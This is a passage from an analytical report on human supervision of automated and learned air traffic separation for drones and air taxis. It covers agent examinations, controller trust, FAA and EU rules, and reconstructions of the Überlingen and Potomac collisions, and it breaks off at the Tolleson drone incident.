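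Both agents failed on safety although neither lost separation, so a test that only counted losses of separation would have missed these failures. Trainee controllers learn to give instructions that remain safe even if no further instruction follows. For example, if an aircraft has to climb through the height of another, the controller first clears it to 1,000 feet below the other aircraft and allows the rest of the climb only when the two can no longer meet. If the radio fails in between, the aircraft stay apart. The assessor found six cases in which Hawk had not ensured separation in this sense, as well as one unsafe clearance.

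This standard would be valuable over a city because it gives the supervisor time. If every manoeuvre is safe until further notice, a late response does no harm. By contrast, the policies tested over Frisco choose a new speed every three seconds, and nothing ensures that the current speeds will remain safe if the next decision doesn't come. By the standard applied to NATS trainees, they might fail on safety even in runs without a near-collision.

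### What an examination can and can't replace

A demanding examination could replace some of a live supervisor's checking. If an agent has shown that it plans ahead, respects agreements with neighbouring sectors and leaves aircraft in a safe state, the supervisor doesn't need to judge each manoeuvre from scratch. Unlike a supervisor, an examiner has half an hour to watch, no other duties and the chance to compare notes with colleagues. Examiners can also identify techniques that look odd but are safe, without delaying anyone.

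Three half-hour exercises are too short to measure rare failures. An agent that gets through all 90 minutes without a loss of separation could still have a true rate of up to two losses an hour, at the usual 95% confidence level. Showing that the rate is below one loss per 1,000 hours would take about 3,000 hours without a loss. A computer can run that many hours and count the losses, but instructors can't watch them all and judge the agent's technique.

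Human trainees take an equally short examination, but they have also had months of teaching, and they continue training with live traffic before they work alone. Instructors know from experience what a person who passes can usually do in an unfamiliar situation. They have no such experience with an agent, which might handle every exercise well and then fail when a position report is wrong or a helicopter without a transponder appears.

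An examination also can't detect later changes. Controllers have to qualify separately for each sector they work, so an agent that passed in Medway would presumably need another test for a different sector, and certainly for a city. It would also need retesting after each of its own updates, and perhaps after a competitor's. Someone has to watch for changes while the agent is in service, even if nobody has to approve individual manoeuvres.

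The omission of communication and human factors also matters, because a live supervisor needs to know what the agent intends and whether it is in difficulty. An agent could pass the tests of all four competencies without being able to convey either.

### How controllers judge colleagues and tools

Controllers already trust some of the people and tools they work with more than others. As part of Project Bluebird, Procter and Rouncefield (2025, *Trustworthy AI*) observed controllers in two UK operations rooms and trainees in simulators, and held discussions with 12 controllers and with instructors at a training college. They argue that trust in a tool has "contours", meaning that controllers trust the same tool in some situations and check it in others.

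One controller described a tool that showed many potential conflicts whenever an aircraft was about to climb. At least half were false alarms, and the controller had to learn to filter them out. Another controller thought a tool was right about 90% of the time and knew where to be careful with the rest: "I've been caught out here before." Procter and Rouncefield conclude that a tool doesn't have to be perfect to be useful, as long as its users know when to doubt it.

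Controllers learn this partly from one another. They work in watches, groups that share the same shifts, and exchange tips about which tools to use for what. Sharing matters more as failures become rarer. If a tool fails in a recognisable way once in 1,000 hours of use, someone who uses it for 100 hours a month will see the failure about once in ten months, but a group of 30 such users will see it about three times a month. A remote supervisor who works alone would miss most of these lessons.

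*Trust & Air Traffic Control* (Procter and Rouncefield, 2026) describes how the controllers judge colleagues in a similar way. They take shortcuts and leave some things unsaid with an experienced colleague whose style they know, but control more cautiously and make their intentions explicit with a newcomer. They trust newcomers at all because they trust the training and testing behind the qualification. They also watch how busy their colleagues are, so they know when to offer help or hold back a request.

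To earn trust in the same way, an agent would first need a qualification that controllers respect, which an examination like Bluebird's might eventually provide. It would also have to be consistent enough for people to learn how it behaves, and show when it is close to its limits, as an overloaded colleague does. Procter and Rouncefield add that users need training in its strengths and weaknesses, and its behaviour must be transparent enough for them to connect a mistake with the circumstances that caused it.

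A learned policy could meet some of these conditions. Once trained, it may behave more consistently than a person. But each update could change where it fails without warning, and what users had learned about the old version would then mislead them. Developers could reduce this risk by updating rarely and publishing the situations where the new version behaves differently.

Users also need a way to check the agent. Controllers in the study compared one tool with another when in doubt, and they are trained never to rely solely on tools. They could check the tools this way because they were separating the traffic themselves and understood it. An urban supervisor may see only one map, which uses the same data as the agent.

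The fieldwork shows how controllers' trust works in practice, but it doesn't measure whether that trust was accurate. A controller who knows where a tool has failed before may still overestimate it everywhere else. Learning by experience also suits tools with frequent, harmless errors, such as spurious alerts, but controllers shouldn't have to learn that way about an agent whose typical error is a near-collision.

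Procter and Rouncefield describe two likely ways for a controller to work with an agent. Either the agent controls the sector and the controller intervenes when its proposed action seems wrong, or the controller stays in charge and accepts or rejects the agent's recommendations. They warn that the first arrangement could erode controllers' skills, and suggest that rotating roles and continued hands-on work may help. UK controllers must already spend at least 14 hours a month controlling traffic to remain qualified. If only software could separate a city's traffic, its supervisors would have no such hands-on work and would have to practise in a simulator.

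## Delivery drones in service and the rules on who must watch them

Around Dallas, competing companies already fly delivery drones through the same airspace with no controller to separate them. Wing and Flytrex, which delivers food, overlap at Little Elm, next to the suburb of Frisco, and at Wylie, further east. In Wylie, a Wing site is 1.36 miles (2.2 kilometres) from the centre of Flytrex's delivery area. Both companies take part in the FAA's UTM Operational Evaluation, which had 17 service providers and operators in January 2026. These details come from a Flytrex press release, which sUAS News published as *Flytrex scales shared airspace framework for drone deliveries* (2026).

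### What the software exchanges before take-off

The companies exchange flight plans under an industry standard, ASTM F3548-21. Before a Flytrex drone takes off, its software converts the planned flight into timed blocks of airspace and queries a shared directory to find other companies with plans nearby. The directory records only roughly where each planned flight is and which company has the details. If Wing has a flight in the area, Flytrex's software requests the details from Wing's software and checks whether any of the two flights' blocks overlap in both space and time.

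Two companies could plan flights through the same block at the same moment, so the directory registers a plan only if the company's software has the latest version of every other plan in the area. The slower company's request fails, and its software has to fetch the new plan and check again.

When two plans clash, the company that registered first normally keeps its plan, and the other changes its route or take-off time. Flytrex says in a press release that the software makes these adjustments without manual coordination between the companies. A clash usually causes at most a short delay, because the second drone is still on the ground.

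This procedure doesn't require machine learning. The software can check whether two blocks overlap by comparing their coordinates and times, using a rule that an engineer can write out in full. Flytrex mentions advances in "route allocation" but doesn't explain how the software picks a new route. A learned component could do this, though the company doesn't claim one, and any route such a component proposed would still have to pass the overlap check. The Dallas flights therefore provide evidence about rule-based separation before take-off, but very little about learned policies like those Sharifi and colleagues trained on simulated traffic over Frisco.

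### What the staff watch

Flytrex's announcement does not include the number of staff or of drones per person. Chancey and Politowicz list 24 delivery drones per person, the largest commercial figure in the research on m:N operation. In the evaluation by Oregon State University and Wing, researchers did not ask the pilots to compare flight plans, and in Dallas the software resolves conflicts between plans before a person could usefully review them. That leaves the person to notice a drone that stops following its plan, or an aircraft that never filed one.

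At the traffic levels of early 2026, this was probably not hard. Flytrex and Wing made about 8,000 deliveries in the two areas over 31 active days, and on most days their operations overlapped for more than ten hours. If the deliveries were spread evenly, each area had at most 13 flights an hour. With ten-minute flights, that is about two drones in the air at a time. By comparison, the simulations over Frisco put 20 drones on four shared routes.

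### What a clean record proves

Flytrex claims the system resolved all overlaps between plans in January and February, with "zero airspace conflicts". It also says that daily flights more than tripled from January to February, and that by June it was sharing airspace with other operators on nearly 10,000 flights a month. CANSO, the trade association of air traffic control providers, says UTM supported 500,000 flights across the United States in the first five months of 2026. All these figures come from the industry, and nobody independent appears to have checked them.

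The press release doesn't define "conflict", but it probably means an overlap between two registered plans. The directory exists to prevent such overlaps, so a count of zero shows that the software worked as designed, but not how close the drones came to one another. The count might exclude cases where a gust pushed a drone out of its block or a helicopter passed between two drones.

Even if we take the claim at face value, 8,000 flights are not many. Suppose each flight has the same small chance p of a conflict, independently of the others. The chance of 8,000 flights without a conflict is (1 − p)^8000. The highest rate that is still compatible with a clean record, at the usual 95% confidence level, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

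(1 − p)^8000 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/8000) ≈ 0.00037

That is about one conflict in 2,700 flights. (A common shortcut is to divide 3 by the number of flights.) At this rate, 10,000 flights a month would produce almost four conflicts. The true rate may well be far lower, but we can't establish that from the record.

The companies would need about three million flights without a conflict to show that the rate is below one conflict per million flights. That would take 25 years at 10,000 flights a month, or two and a half years at the national rate that CANSO reports. The shorter estimate assumes that all those flights would share airspace with a competitor and that everyone would count conflicts in the same way.

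The calculation also treats every flight as equally risky. But a faulty software update could affect hundreds of flights at once, and the number of possible conflicts grows faster than the traffic. Flights on quiet days in January are therefore weak evidence of how safe a busy day in June would be.

It would help to know how often the plans clashed. If 8,000 flights produced only 100 clashes and the software resolved them all, the software could still fail in up to 3% of clashes. Flytrex has the number of clashes and could publish it.

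### Is planning before take-off enough?

Companies in the drone industry disagree about the limits of this method. Wing and the helicopter manufacturer Robinson differ over strategic deconfliction and "dynamic" deconfliction during flight, according to Aviation Week's *Drone Traffic Growth Raises Low-Altitude Deconfliction Challenges*.

A good reason to rely on planning is that anyone can test it. Two blocks of airspace either overlap or don't, so a test program can present thousands of pairs and check every answer. The FAA already requires suppliers of conflict detection to submit a report from an accepted test program, according to its *USS NTAP Service Evaluation Matrix Template*, the form it uses in its current approval process. A manoeuvre in flight is harder to check, because the right choice depends on what the other aircraft does next.

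Preflight planning also gives people time to act, because a drone on the ground can wait ten minutes while somebody works out what is wrong. Two drones one kilometre apart and closing at 50 metres per second would meet in 20 seconds, so in-flight deconfliction will be automatic whether or not a rule requires a supervisor.

One argument for in-flight deconfliction is that flights don't always go to plan. *Safety Benefit Analysis of Conformance Monitoring for Situation Awareness in UTM* (Xue, Kuo and colleagues, 2025) analyses situations in which strategic coordination alone can't ensure safety. In those situations, drones need at least conformance monitoring, which warns operators when an aircraft has left its planned airspace, and perhaps other deconfliction services. Somebody still has to act on the warning. If that person takes 30 seconds, as the Reaper pilots did with the second of two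 simultaneous conflicts, a drone flying at 25 metres per second will have travelled another 750 metres.

How often this happens is also disputed. A Commercial UAV News article on the FAA's model for low-altitude airspace describes a layer for changes during flight, because flights don't go exactly to plan. But the article forecasts relatively few requests to deviate, compared with the traffic that controllers manage in conventional airspace.

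The other argument is about density. A drone flying at 25 metres per second crosses a reserved block one kilometre long in 40 seconds. With a margin of 30 seconds at either end, the reservation lasts 100 seconds, so the block can take at most 36 drones an hour. It could take 360 if drones adjusted their speeds in flight and followed each other ten seconds apart. Companies could reserve smaller blocks, but the wind would then push drones out of them more often.

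Little Elm has 13 flights an hour and does not need the extra capacity yet. Skypuzzler, which is developing a "digital air traffic controller", says in-flight deconfliction could become necessary as operations grow beyond today's relatively low densities, according to Aviation Week's *Skypuzzler Targets Tactical Deconfliction As Drone Ops Scale*. The company has a commercial interest in this claim, but the arithmetic supports it. Mehrnaz Sabet's team at Cornell, which also works on in-flight deconfliction, could not fly 100 drones at once, so the students built a virtual city to compare traffic models and separation algorithms, NASA reports. They then set out to test how well the simulation matched real drones. Much of the evidence that in-flight deconfliction works at high density therefore comes from simulation, whereas planning has been used commercially, but only in light traffic.

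Flight planning and in-flight separation tools largely complement each other. In air-taxi simulations by Chen and colleagues, a learned in-flight tool did hardly better than no tool when demand was uncapped. Planning alone seems sufficient for a few drones that all file plans and keep to them. It becomes less adequate as traffic grows or drones stray from their plans, and it doesn't cover aircraft outside the network.

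### Coordinators instead of pilots

US companies currently need case-by-case permission to fly drones beyond the operator's line of sight. On 7 August 2025, the FAA (2025) proposed replacing this system with general rules, known as Part 108, and also proposed rules for the companies that supply traffic data. The FAA had until 7 December 2026 to issue the final version. The White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs had been reviewing it since 10 July, according to AVweb, and had not finished by 3 December. The details below come from the proposal and may change.

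The FAA's proposed rule for drone flights beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS) has no pilot in the usual sense. The agency's *BVLOS Fact Sheet* describes two roles at the larger, certified companies. An operations supervisor is responsible for overall safety and security and for staff training. Flight coordinators oversee the aircraft directly and intervene "to ensure safe conditions, if necessary". Neither role requires a pilot certificate. The FAA explains in the proposal, as quoted by DroneXL (2025), that the industry has come to rely "on technology rather than human interaction or intervention to ensure safe flight".

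Much of that technology would belong to automated data service providers, the successors of today's UTM suppliers. They would compare flight plans and check that drones keep to them. The proposed Part 146 would require these providers to hold an FAA certificate and classify them as air agencies, like flight schools, according to Flying's *Breaking Down the BVLOS Drone Proposal*. A drone company could also provide its own service if it met the same requirements.

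The obligations would increase with the number of people below, across five density categories summarised by the training company Pilot Institute. From Category 3, which begins within a mile of a group of 25 people, companies would have to use an approved method of strategic deconfliction. Only drones in Category 5, within half a mile of a group of 2,500, would also have to detect and avoid aircraft that don't broadcast their position.

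The proposal sets no general limit on how many drones one coordinator may watch. The FAA would judge case by case any plan to fly several drones, and Pilot Institute reports that the manufacturer's manual would have to give a ratio of aircraft to coordinators. Having the manufacturer give a ratio makes some sense, since the right number depends on how often a particular drone needs help. But it also depends on weather, local traffic and how many drones need help at once, which a manufacturer can't know in advance. Manufacturers also have a commercial reason to publish a high ratio.

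A delivery company with an ordinary permit could fly up to 100 drones. If a storm closed the landing sites and one coordinator had to redirect all 100 individually, at the pace of the Reaper pilots, the last drone would wait almost 22 minutes. By then, most would have finished their deliveries or run low on battery. The coordinator could manage this only if the drones responded automatically or a single command could redirect them all.

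The coordinator would work mostly with such broad commands. According to DLA Piper (2025), industry groups and many operators objected to this because the simplified controls would effectively rule out flying a drone by hand. Losing manual control matters little in a conflict between two drones, as there is rarely time to take over and steer. It could matter more in slow emergencies, such as when a drone hovers over a garden and its software can't find a safe place to land.

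Some experts think the proposal is inconsistent about supervision. Autonomy Global's *The Delta Between Approved BVLOS Operations and FAA NPRM* reports that a single supervisor may oversee a whole fleet in certain cases, such as when the system has passed a validation check or the company has designated a flight coordinator. Such a supervisor would have only broad organisational control over many simultaneous missions. That may be enough for scheduled inspections of a substation, but in airspace with several competing fleets, "oversee" would need a more specific definition before anyone could judge whether one person can do it.

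### Training for events that seldom happen

A new coordinator would need five hours of supervised experience with the drone's make and model, and then at least five hours every 12 months to stay current, according to Pilot Institute. UK air traffic controllers must work at least 14 hours a month. The comparison is a little unfair because coordinators, unlike controllers, would not separate traffic manually.

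The number of hours may also be the wrong thing to regulate. Suppose a type of drone averages one serious abnormal event per 100 flight hours. A trainee who watches one drone for five hours has a 5% chance of seeing such an event. With 20 drones, the chance that one occurs rises to 63%, but the trainee may be looking elsewhere when it happens. Requiring coordinators to practise specific failures in a simulator, such as a lost radio link or a false position, would prepare them better than more hours of watching normal flights.

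Fatigue rules would allow up to 14 hours of duty a day and 50 a week. One of the Reaper pilots recommended two-hour duty periods for someone supervising five drones. Staff need not spend all their duty hours at the screen, so a company could comply and still rotate them sensibly, but the summary of the rule does not indicate that it would be required to.

The proposal would at least create better records than press releases. Companies would have to record who was assigned to each flight, and data providers would have to record software revisions, so an investigator could compare incidents before and after an update. The FAA's fact sheet lists unplanned landings, lost communication and failures of an automated data service among the events companies must report. It doesn't list drones that come too close to each other, although Pilot Institute expects the FAA to require reports of near misses.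 Without those reports, the FAA couldn't tell whether "zero conflicts" also means that the drones kept their distance.

### Who gives way to whom

The most contested part of the proposal is when drones must give way to helicopters and light aircraft. Drones must currently give way to all crewed aircraft. Under Part 108 they would have the right of way over crewed aircraft that don't broadcast their position, except near airports and heliports, in the controlled airspace around larger airports, and over the most densely populated areas. The FAA asked for further comments on this between 28 January and 11 February 2026. Many people had already argued that rules that vary by location would confuse pilots, according to Crowell & Moring's *FAA Invites Fresh Input On Expansive Drone Rule* (2026).

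Suppose a helicopter flying at 60 metres per second meets a drone head-on at 25. By the FAA's figure, a pilot needs 12.5 seconds to see another aircraft and begin to move away, and in that time the two close by more than a kilometre. At that distance, a drone 1.5 metres across looks about a sixth as wide as the full moon, so a pilot looking for other traffic could easily miss it.

If the helicopter doesn't broadcast and the drone has no sensor that can detect it, the helicopter won't appear on the flight coordinator's map. In that encounter, the rule would depend on the coordinator and a pilot who can hardly see the drone. Requiring every aircraft to broadcast would help. So would requiring drones to detect non-broadcasting aircraft everywhere, not just in Category 5 areas. Both measures cost money, and the argument is partly about who should pay.

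The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found gaps in the FAA's planning for communications and collision avoidance between crewed and uncrewed aircraft, AVweb reports. The exchange of plans between drone companies doesn't fill those gaps, even when it works well.

### Europe: U-space and the right to override

The European Union has had rules for drone traffic since January 2023. Under Implementing Regulation 2021/664, a country can designate an area as U-space airspace, where drone operators must use certified service providers. The basic services are remote identification, information on airspace restrictions, flight authorisation and traffic information. Before authorising a flight, the provider checks that the flight doesn't overlap with another in space and time. If two flights have equal priority, the provider authorises the one requested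 first, much as in Dallas.

Traffic information is the more demanding service for a supervisor. The provider must tell the drone operator about nearby aircraft, but the regulation does not require it to recommend a manoeuvre, and the operator must act to avoid a collision. Remote pilots in the ACAS Xu trials were much slower when they had to choose a manoeuvre and consult a controller than when the system ordered one. A person supervising several drones with only traffic information would probably be slow too. An operator could comply by automating the response, but then someone has to ensure that different companies' automatic manoeuvres don't conflict.

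Air traffic controllers have a more manageable role. In controlled airspace, they can temporarily close part of a U-space area to drones, for example to let an ambulance helicopter through. Outside controlled airspace, Europe requires crewed aircraft entering U-space to make their position electronically visible, whereas the US proposal would rely partly on their pilots seeing the drones. A comment in Unmanned Airspace's *The FAA's BVLOS NPRM* suggests the American approach could encourage Europe to introduce U-space faster.

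If the software that separates the drones uses machine learning, a second set of European rules becomes relevant. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sorts AI applications into six levels by how authority is split between the software and the person. The table gives examples of these levels for drone separation over a city.

| Level | Division of work | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Software helps gather and analyse information | It highlights two drones that are getting close |
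| 1B | Software helps the person decide | It suggests a slower speed, and the person chooses |
| 2A | Software carries out tasks under the person's direction | It slows a drone after the person has approved the plan |
| 2B | Person and software share decisions and adapt to each other | They divide the conflicts between them as traffic changes |
| 3A | Software decides and acts, and the person can override it | It changes speeds by itself, with a cancel button |
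| 3B | Software decides and acts, and nobody can override it | It changes speeds by itself, without one |

A learned policy like those over Frisco would formally be at level 3A if the supervisor had a cancel button. But the policy makes its next choice before a person could respond to the last one, so for most decisions the supervisor would be in the same position as at level 3B. A regulator could avoid this confusion by basing the level on measured response times instead of the buttons on the screen.

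EASA's detailed 2024 guidance covers only levels 1 and 2, and deals with supervised and unsupervised learning. The Frisco policies would fall outside it both because they act by themselves and because they come from reinforcement learning, so a company could not get one approved by following that guidance alone.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act also requires human oversight. Developers of high-risk AI must design it so that people can understand its limits, notice when it malfunctions, avoid relying on it too much, override it and stop it safely. Article 14 doesn't apply directly to aviation products already covered by EU aviation law, but the European Commission must take such requirements into account when it writes aviation rules on AI that performs a safety function. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes managing road traffic but not air traffic.

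Some of these demands would be hard to meet over a city. Training can teach people that they tend to trust reliable software too much, but it doesn't give them another way to find the conflict the software missed. A safe stop is harder still, because if a supervisor switches off a tool that separates 40 air taxis, the taxis are still in flight. Their current speeds and routes would have to keep them apart until something else took over. NATS applies this standard to trainee controllers, but the Frisco policies don't guarantee it. Article 14 would be most useful if aviation regulators turned it into a requirement like this that engineers could test.

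### A new set of flight rules for air taxis

Conventional aircraft fly either under visual rules, where pilots watch for other aircraft, or under instrument rules, where controllers do most of the work of keeping aircraft apart. Parts of the industry want to add a third set of rules, under which software would separate the aircraft. Boeing's *Concept of Operations for Conduct of Flight under Automated Flight Rules* (2025), a final draft, proposes such rules for both crewed and uncrewed aircraft.

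SkyGrid and Wisk's *Enabling Scalable Urban Air Mobility Through Automated Flight Rules* (2026) sets out the version for air taxis. The companies expect air taxis to fly mostly below 4,000 feet (1,200 metres), often in the controlled airspace around airports. Automated systems would manage most of this traffic, while controllers would keep their existing responsibilities and handle air taxis only at a strategic level. According to SkyGrid's *Automated Flight Rules*, the taxis would fly in a new type of airspace called Class X, and software would manage conflicts in phases that begin on the ground. These proposals are not law, and they share a commercial interest because Boeing owns Wisk.

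The controllers' part of this plan looks realistic in normal operations, because they would only set limits, such as how many taxis may enter an area. In the Dallas simulations, controllers managed more air taxis when they had to talk less to each one, and these rules would remove almost all of that talking.

The plan is much less convincing if the software stops. With ten landing pads, each handling 80 landings an hour, and flights of 15 minutes, about 200 air taxis would be in the air at once. A controller who had been handling only strategic questions would not know where most of them were going. The backup would have to be another automated system, or enough spacing for every taxi to reach a landing pad without further instructions. That spacing would reduce the number of flights, which the plan is meant to increase.

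The edge of Class X would also cause problems. An air taxi at 75 metres per second that turns towards the boundary from 500 metres away crosses it in less than seven seconds. It may then be in front of an airliner for which the controller is still responsible. Rules that keep the controller responsible should also provide a buffer wide enough for a person to react. A remote pilot who consults a controller takes 19 seconds on average to send a command, and the buffer would have to be about 1.4 kilometres wide to cover that time alone.

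## Accident investigations where supervised separation failed

No published accident investigation appears to involve a learned policy separating aircraft. Three accidents are still worth reconstructing for what they show about people, alerts and authority. Two were mid-air collisions, over Germany in 2002 and Washington in 2025, and in both, the automatic warnings came from systems that follow fixed rules. In the third, two delivery drones hit a crane in Arizona, and the official account mentions no learned tool. Recordings give the time of many events to the second, so we can compare what people did with what they could have known at the time.

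### Überlingen: contradictory orders seven seconds apart

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 freighter and a Tupolev 154 airliner collided near the town of Überlingen, killing all 71 people on board. According to the German investigators' report, the BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), the Boeing reached 36,000 feet (about 11 kilometres) at 21:29:50, and the Tupolev's crew called the Zurich control centre from the same height 21 seconds later. For the next five minutes, Zurich was responsible for two aircraft at the same height on crossing courses.

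Both aircraft carried the traffic alert and collision avoidance system (TCAS), which works independently of the controller. It first gives a traffic advisory, a spoken "traffic, traffic" that prompts the crew to look for another aircraft. If the danger grows, it gives a resolution advisory, a command to climb or descend. The systems on the two aircraft coordinate, so one crew hears "climb" and the other "descend".

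| Seconds before collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | Both crews hear the traffic advisory |
| 43 | The controller begins an eight-second instruction to the Tupolev to descend quickly to 35,000 feet |
| 36 | TCAS commands the Boeing to descend and the Tupolev to climb, just as the Tupolev's crew begins to descend |
| 34 | The Boeing's pilot switches off the autopilot and begins to descend |
| 33 | A spare pilot in the Tupolev's cockpit points out the command to climb, and the pilot in command replies that the controller is guiding them down |
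| 29 | The controller repeats the instruction, and the Tupolev's crew acknowledges it |
| 22 | TCAS commands the Boeing to descend faster |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew reports its TCAS descent to Zurich |
| 8 | TCAS commands the Tupolev to climb faster, but it keeps descending |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

The Tupolev's crew hesitated thirty seconds before the collision, when the pilot pulled back on the control column and the descent stopped getting steeper. A second later the controller repeated his instruction, and two seconds after that the pilot was pushing it forward again. The controller also told the crew that the other aircraft was ahead and to the right, when it was on the left.

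Either the controller's instruction or TCAS could probably have prevented the collision if both crews had followed the same one. The Boeing and the Tupolev had each descended 1,110 feet by the time they collided. If either had stayed level, the other would have passed roughly 1,100 feet (340 metres) below it.

The BFU named two immediate causes. The controller noticed the conflict too late to ensure the prescribed separation, and the Tupolev's crew kept descending against the TCAS command. Staffing contributed to the first cause. For years, Skyguide, the Swiss company that ran the centre, had tolerated one controller working alone at night while the other rested. A second controller would have had five minutes to notice the conflict instead of 43 seconds to solve it. Skyguide accepted that it had not been running its controller training and safety management properly, according to FlightGlobal's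 *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*.

The BFU called the rules behind the second cause incomplete and partly contradictory. Regulators and manufacturers had read the international rules on TCAS differently. The rule is now much clearer. Under the guidance for American crews, summarised in slides by the US National Transportation Safety Board, the NTSB (2026), pilots should respond to a resolution advisory immediately, even if it conflicts with the controller's instructions. According to the pilot-training site Code7700, US pilots had always done this, and the International Civil Aviation Organization now agrees.

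There is a good argument for giving TCAS precedence over the controller here. TCAS can send coordinated commands to both aircraft at once, while a controller speaks to one at a time and needed eight seconds for a single instruction. A person who overrides only one of the two coordinated manoeuvres can cause a collision.

The same rule would be harder to write for traffic over a city. It depends on a shared system and on a distinct moment when a command begins, but rival companies may not share a system, and a policy that picks a new speed every three seconds has no such moment. A supervisor who cancelled one drone's speed change would need to know whether another drone's movements depended on it.

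### Washington: a quick response with too little in it

On 29 January 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter and American Airlines flight 5342, a regional jet, collided over the Potomac River about half a mile from Reagan National Airport. All 67 people aboard died. The collision occurred 278 feet (85 metres) above sea level, a height at which delivery drones fly.

The NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) describes an arrangement close to management by exception. The helicopter was following a published river route that passed close to the approach path of runway 33. Normally, a controller would have kept the two aircraft 1.5 miles apart horizontally or 500 feet apart vertically. Under visual separation, however, a crew that reports seeing the other aircraft becomes responsible for avoiding it, with no fixed minimum distance. The controller then watches and steps in if something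 looks wrong.

About two minutes before the collision, the controller told the helicopter crew about the jet, which was 6.5 nautical miles (12 kilometres) away and circling to runway 33. Poor reception cut out the word "circling", which would have warned the crew that the jet would turn. The jet was one of five airliners approaching in the dark. The instructor pilot reported the traffic in sight and asked for visual separation, which the controller approved. According to the NTSB, the instructor had not positively identified the jet.

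The controller had no easy way to discover this mistake. He could ask the crew whether they saw the jet, but they might say yes while looking at the wrong lights.

*On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, by the NTSB's chairwoman (Homendy, 2026), describes a busy controller who was working both the helicopter and airliner positions, which other staff could have divided between them. Some 10 to 15 minutes before the collision, he had ten aircraft and felt "a little overwhelmed". He thought about asking for the positions to be split, but carried on after a helicopter left. About 90 seconds before the collision he had twelve aircraft, and he and the traffic exchanged 29 radio transmissions in the last two minutes.

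The tower's conflict alert began 26 seconds before the collision. The aircraft were closing at roughly 200 knots (about 100 metres per second), so they were then about 1.4 nautical miles (2.7 kilometres) apart. By the ordinary standard, they had already lost separation or were just about to. Visual separation had allowed them to get closer than the distance at which an alert would normally have given warning.

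Six seconds later, the controller asked the helicopter crew whether they had the jet in sight. His response was faster than the 8-second average for urgent alerts in the remote-pilot model by Guendel and colleagues. Three seconds after the question, he told the crew to pass behind the jet, but one of the helicopter's pilots pressed a transmit switch for 0.8 seconds and blocked the words "pass behind that". The instructor replied that an aircraft was in sight and asked again for visual separation. The controller approved it and turned to another airliner, which was calling for the third time.

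The instructor's reply left out the instruction to pass behind, and that omission was the only clue that the crew had not heard it. In Saephan and Sadler's recordings, pilots sometimes skipped such readbacks to save time. A data link that confirms each command automatically would remove this weakness, but it couldn't confirm that the crew was looking at the right aircraft.

Under FAA procedures, a controller who recognises that two aircraft are dangerously close should give a safety alert with the other aircraft's position and, if feasible, an instruction to turn, climb or descend, ending with "immediately". The controller gave neither crew such an alert and had never told the jet's crew about the helicopter. The NTSB concluded that an alert could have allowed either crew to avoid the collision.

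The missing information also caused delay. According to FAA figures, a pilot avoiding another aircraft by eye spends most of the response time recognising the collision course and choosing which way to turn. The instruction "turn left immediately" spares the pilot most of that work, whereas a pilot who is asked "do you have it in sight?" still has to do all of it, at night and against a background of city lights.

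Homendy explains that a capable controller might still ask the question because it takes less thought than working out a position, a distance and a safe manoeuvre. The controller also expected the helicopter to keep clear, because crews using visual separation nearly always did. An overloaded supervisor of air taxis would probably also choose the shortest command, so the display should make the correct command the easiest to send.

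### Warnings that stopped short

The controller's conflict alert gave too little indication of how serious the situation was, and the NTSB wants the FAA to redesign it to better reflect severity. When crews routinely keep clear of each other by eye, a proximity alert can sound in encounters that end as planned. After another collision, at North Las Vegas in 2022, the controller called such alerts "white noise", according to the pilots' association AOPA.

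The Washington alert also stopped seven seconds before the collision and started again only at impact. A supervisor could easily take the silence to mean that the problem had been solved.

The jet's crew heard "traffic, traffic" from TCAS 19 seconds before the collision. Airline procedures required them to look for the other aircraft but forbade them to manoeuvre on that advisory alone. TCAS did not issue a resolution advisory, which commands a manoeuvre, because it suppresses those at low altitude. The rule adopted after Überlingen, that crews must obey such commands, therefore did not apply. The pilots detected the helicopter only about one second before impact.

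In simulations of the accident, a newer collision avoidance system, modified to give commands at lower altitudes, cut the risk of collision by more than 90%. The simulations covered only this encounter, and low-altitude commands could cause problems elsewhere, so the NTSB asked the FAA to evaluate them first. That evaluation matters for air taxis, which would spend much of each flight near the ground.

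The earliest available warning was from a tablet application on board the helicopter, which could have alerted the crew 48 seconds before the collision. But Army pilots did not usually watch the tablets on these low routes, and their helmets could not receive the tablets' sound. Counting the alerts that a system can generate therefore overstates its protection, because crews never see or hear some of them.

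### More people, and earlier warnings

Two other people in the tower might have noticed the conflict. The assistant controller was writing down what the helicopters were doing when the alert sounded. According to Homendy, the NTSB believes the assistant should have been watching the aircraft and written the notes later.

The tower's operations supervisor was listening to the radio traffic on a loudspeaker and looking out of the window. He later said there had been only one helicopter at a time, when there had been up to five. He had been supervising for over two hours after working other positions, and the NTSB thinks his alertness had probably declined. Controllers had strict limits on time without a break, but supervisors did not. An experiment the NTSB cites found that after more than 90 minutes of watching, people took longer to notice two aircraft at the same height on the same path.

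Adding a supervisor of supervisors therefore gives less protection than it seems to, because the same conditions can lead everyone to miss a conflict. In the tower, the same surge in traffic occupied two of the three people, and all three were used to helicopter pilots keeping clear by eye. If each person had independently had a 20% chance of missing a conflict, all three would have missed it less than 1% of the time.

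The NTSB put most of the blame on failures that preceded the accident. Its statement of probable cause begins with the FAA's decision to place a helicopter route so close to a runway approach, the FAA's failure to review the route and act on warnings, and the air traffic system's overreliance on visual separation. Several sources of data had shown signs of the danger, including repeated close encounters between helicopters and airliners, and controllers had raised concerns. Earlier inspections of the tower had found helicopters flying close to arriving aircraft when neither crew had received traffic information. Army helicopters also regularly exceeded the route's maximum height.

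In 2023, the approach control centre asked for fewer arrivals per hour. One of its managers said nobody passed the request up because it was "too political". Tower controllers were meant to get arrivals at least four miles apart, but about 40% of the time the spacing was smaller. To make room for departures, the controllers asked some pilots to circle to runway 33, which took the jets towards the helicopter route.

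This is strong evidence for supervising by setting limits on traffic. Capping arrivals, or closing the helicopter route while jets were using runway 33, could have removed the conflict before anyone had to respond to an alert. After the accident, the FAA removed that section of the route from its charts. A city that lets air taxis cross helicopter routes could impose similar restrictions before the first flight, if someone has the authority to refuse traffic.

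### Tolleson: seven minutes between a lost drone and the next departure

On the morning of 1 October 2025, two Amazon MK30 delivery drones hit the same construction crane in Tolleson, a suburb of Phoenix. Nobody was hurt. NTSB Reports (2025), an independent database that reproduces the agency's records, gives a timeline for the first drone:

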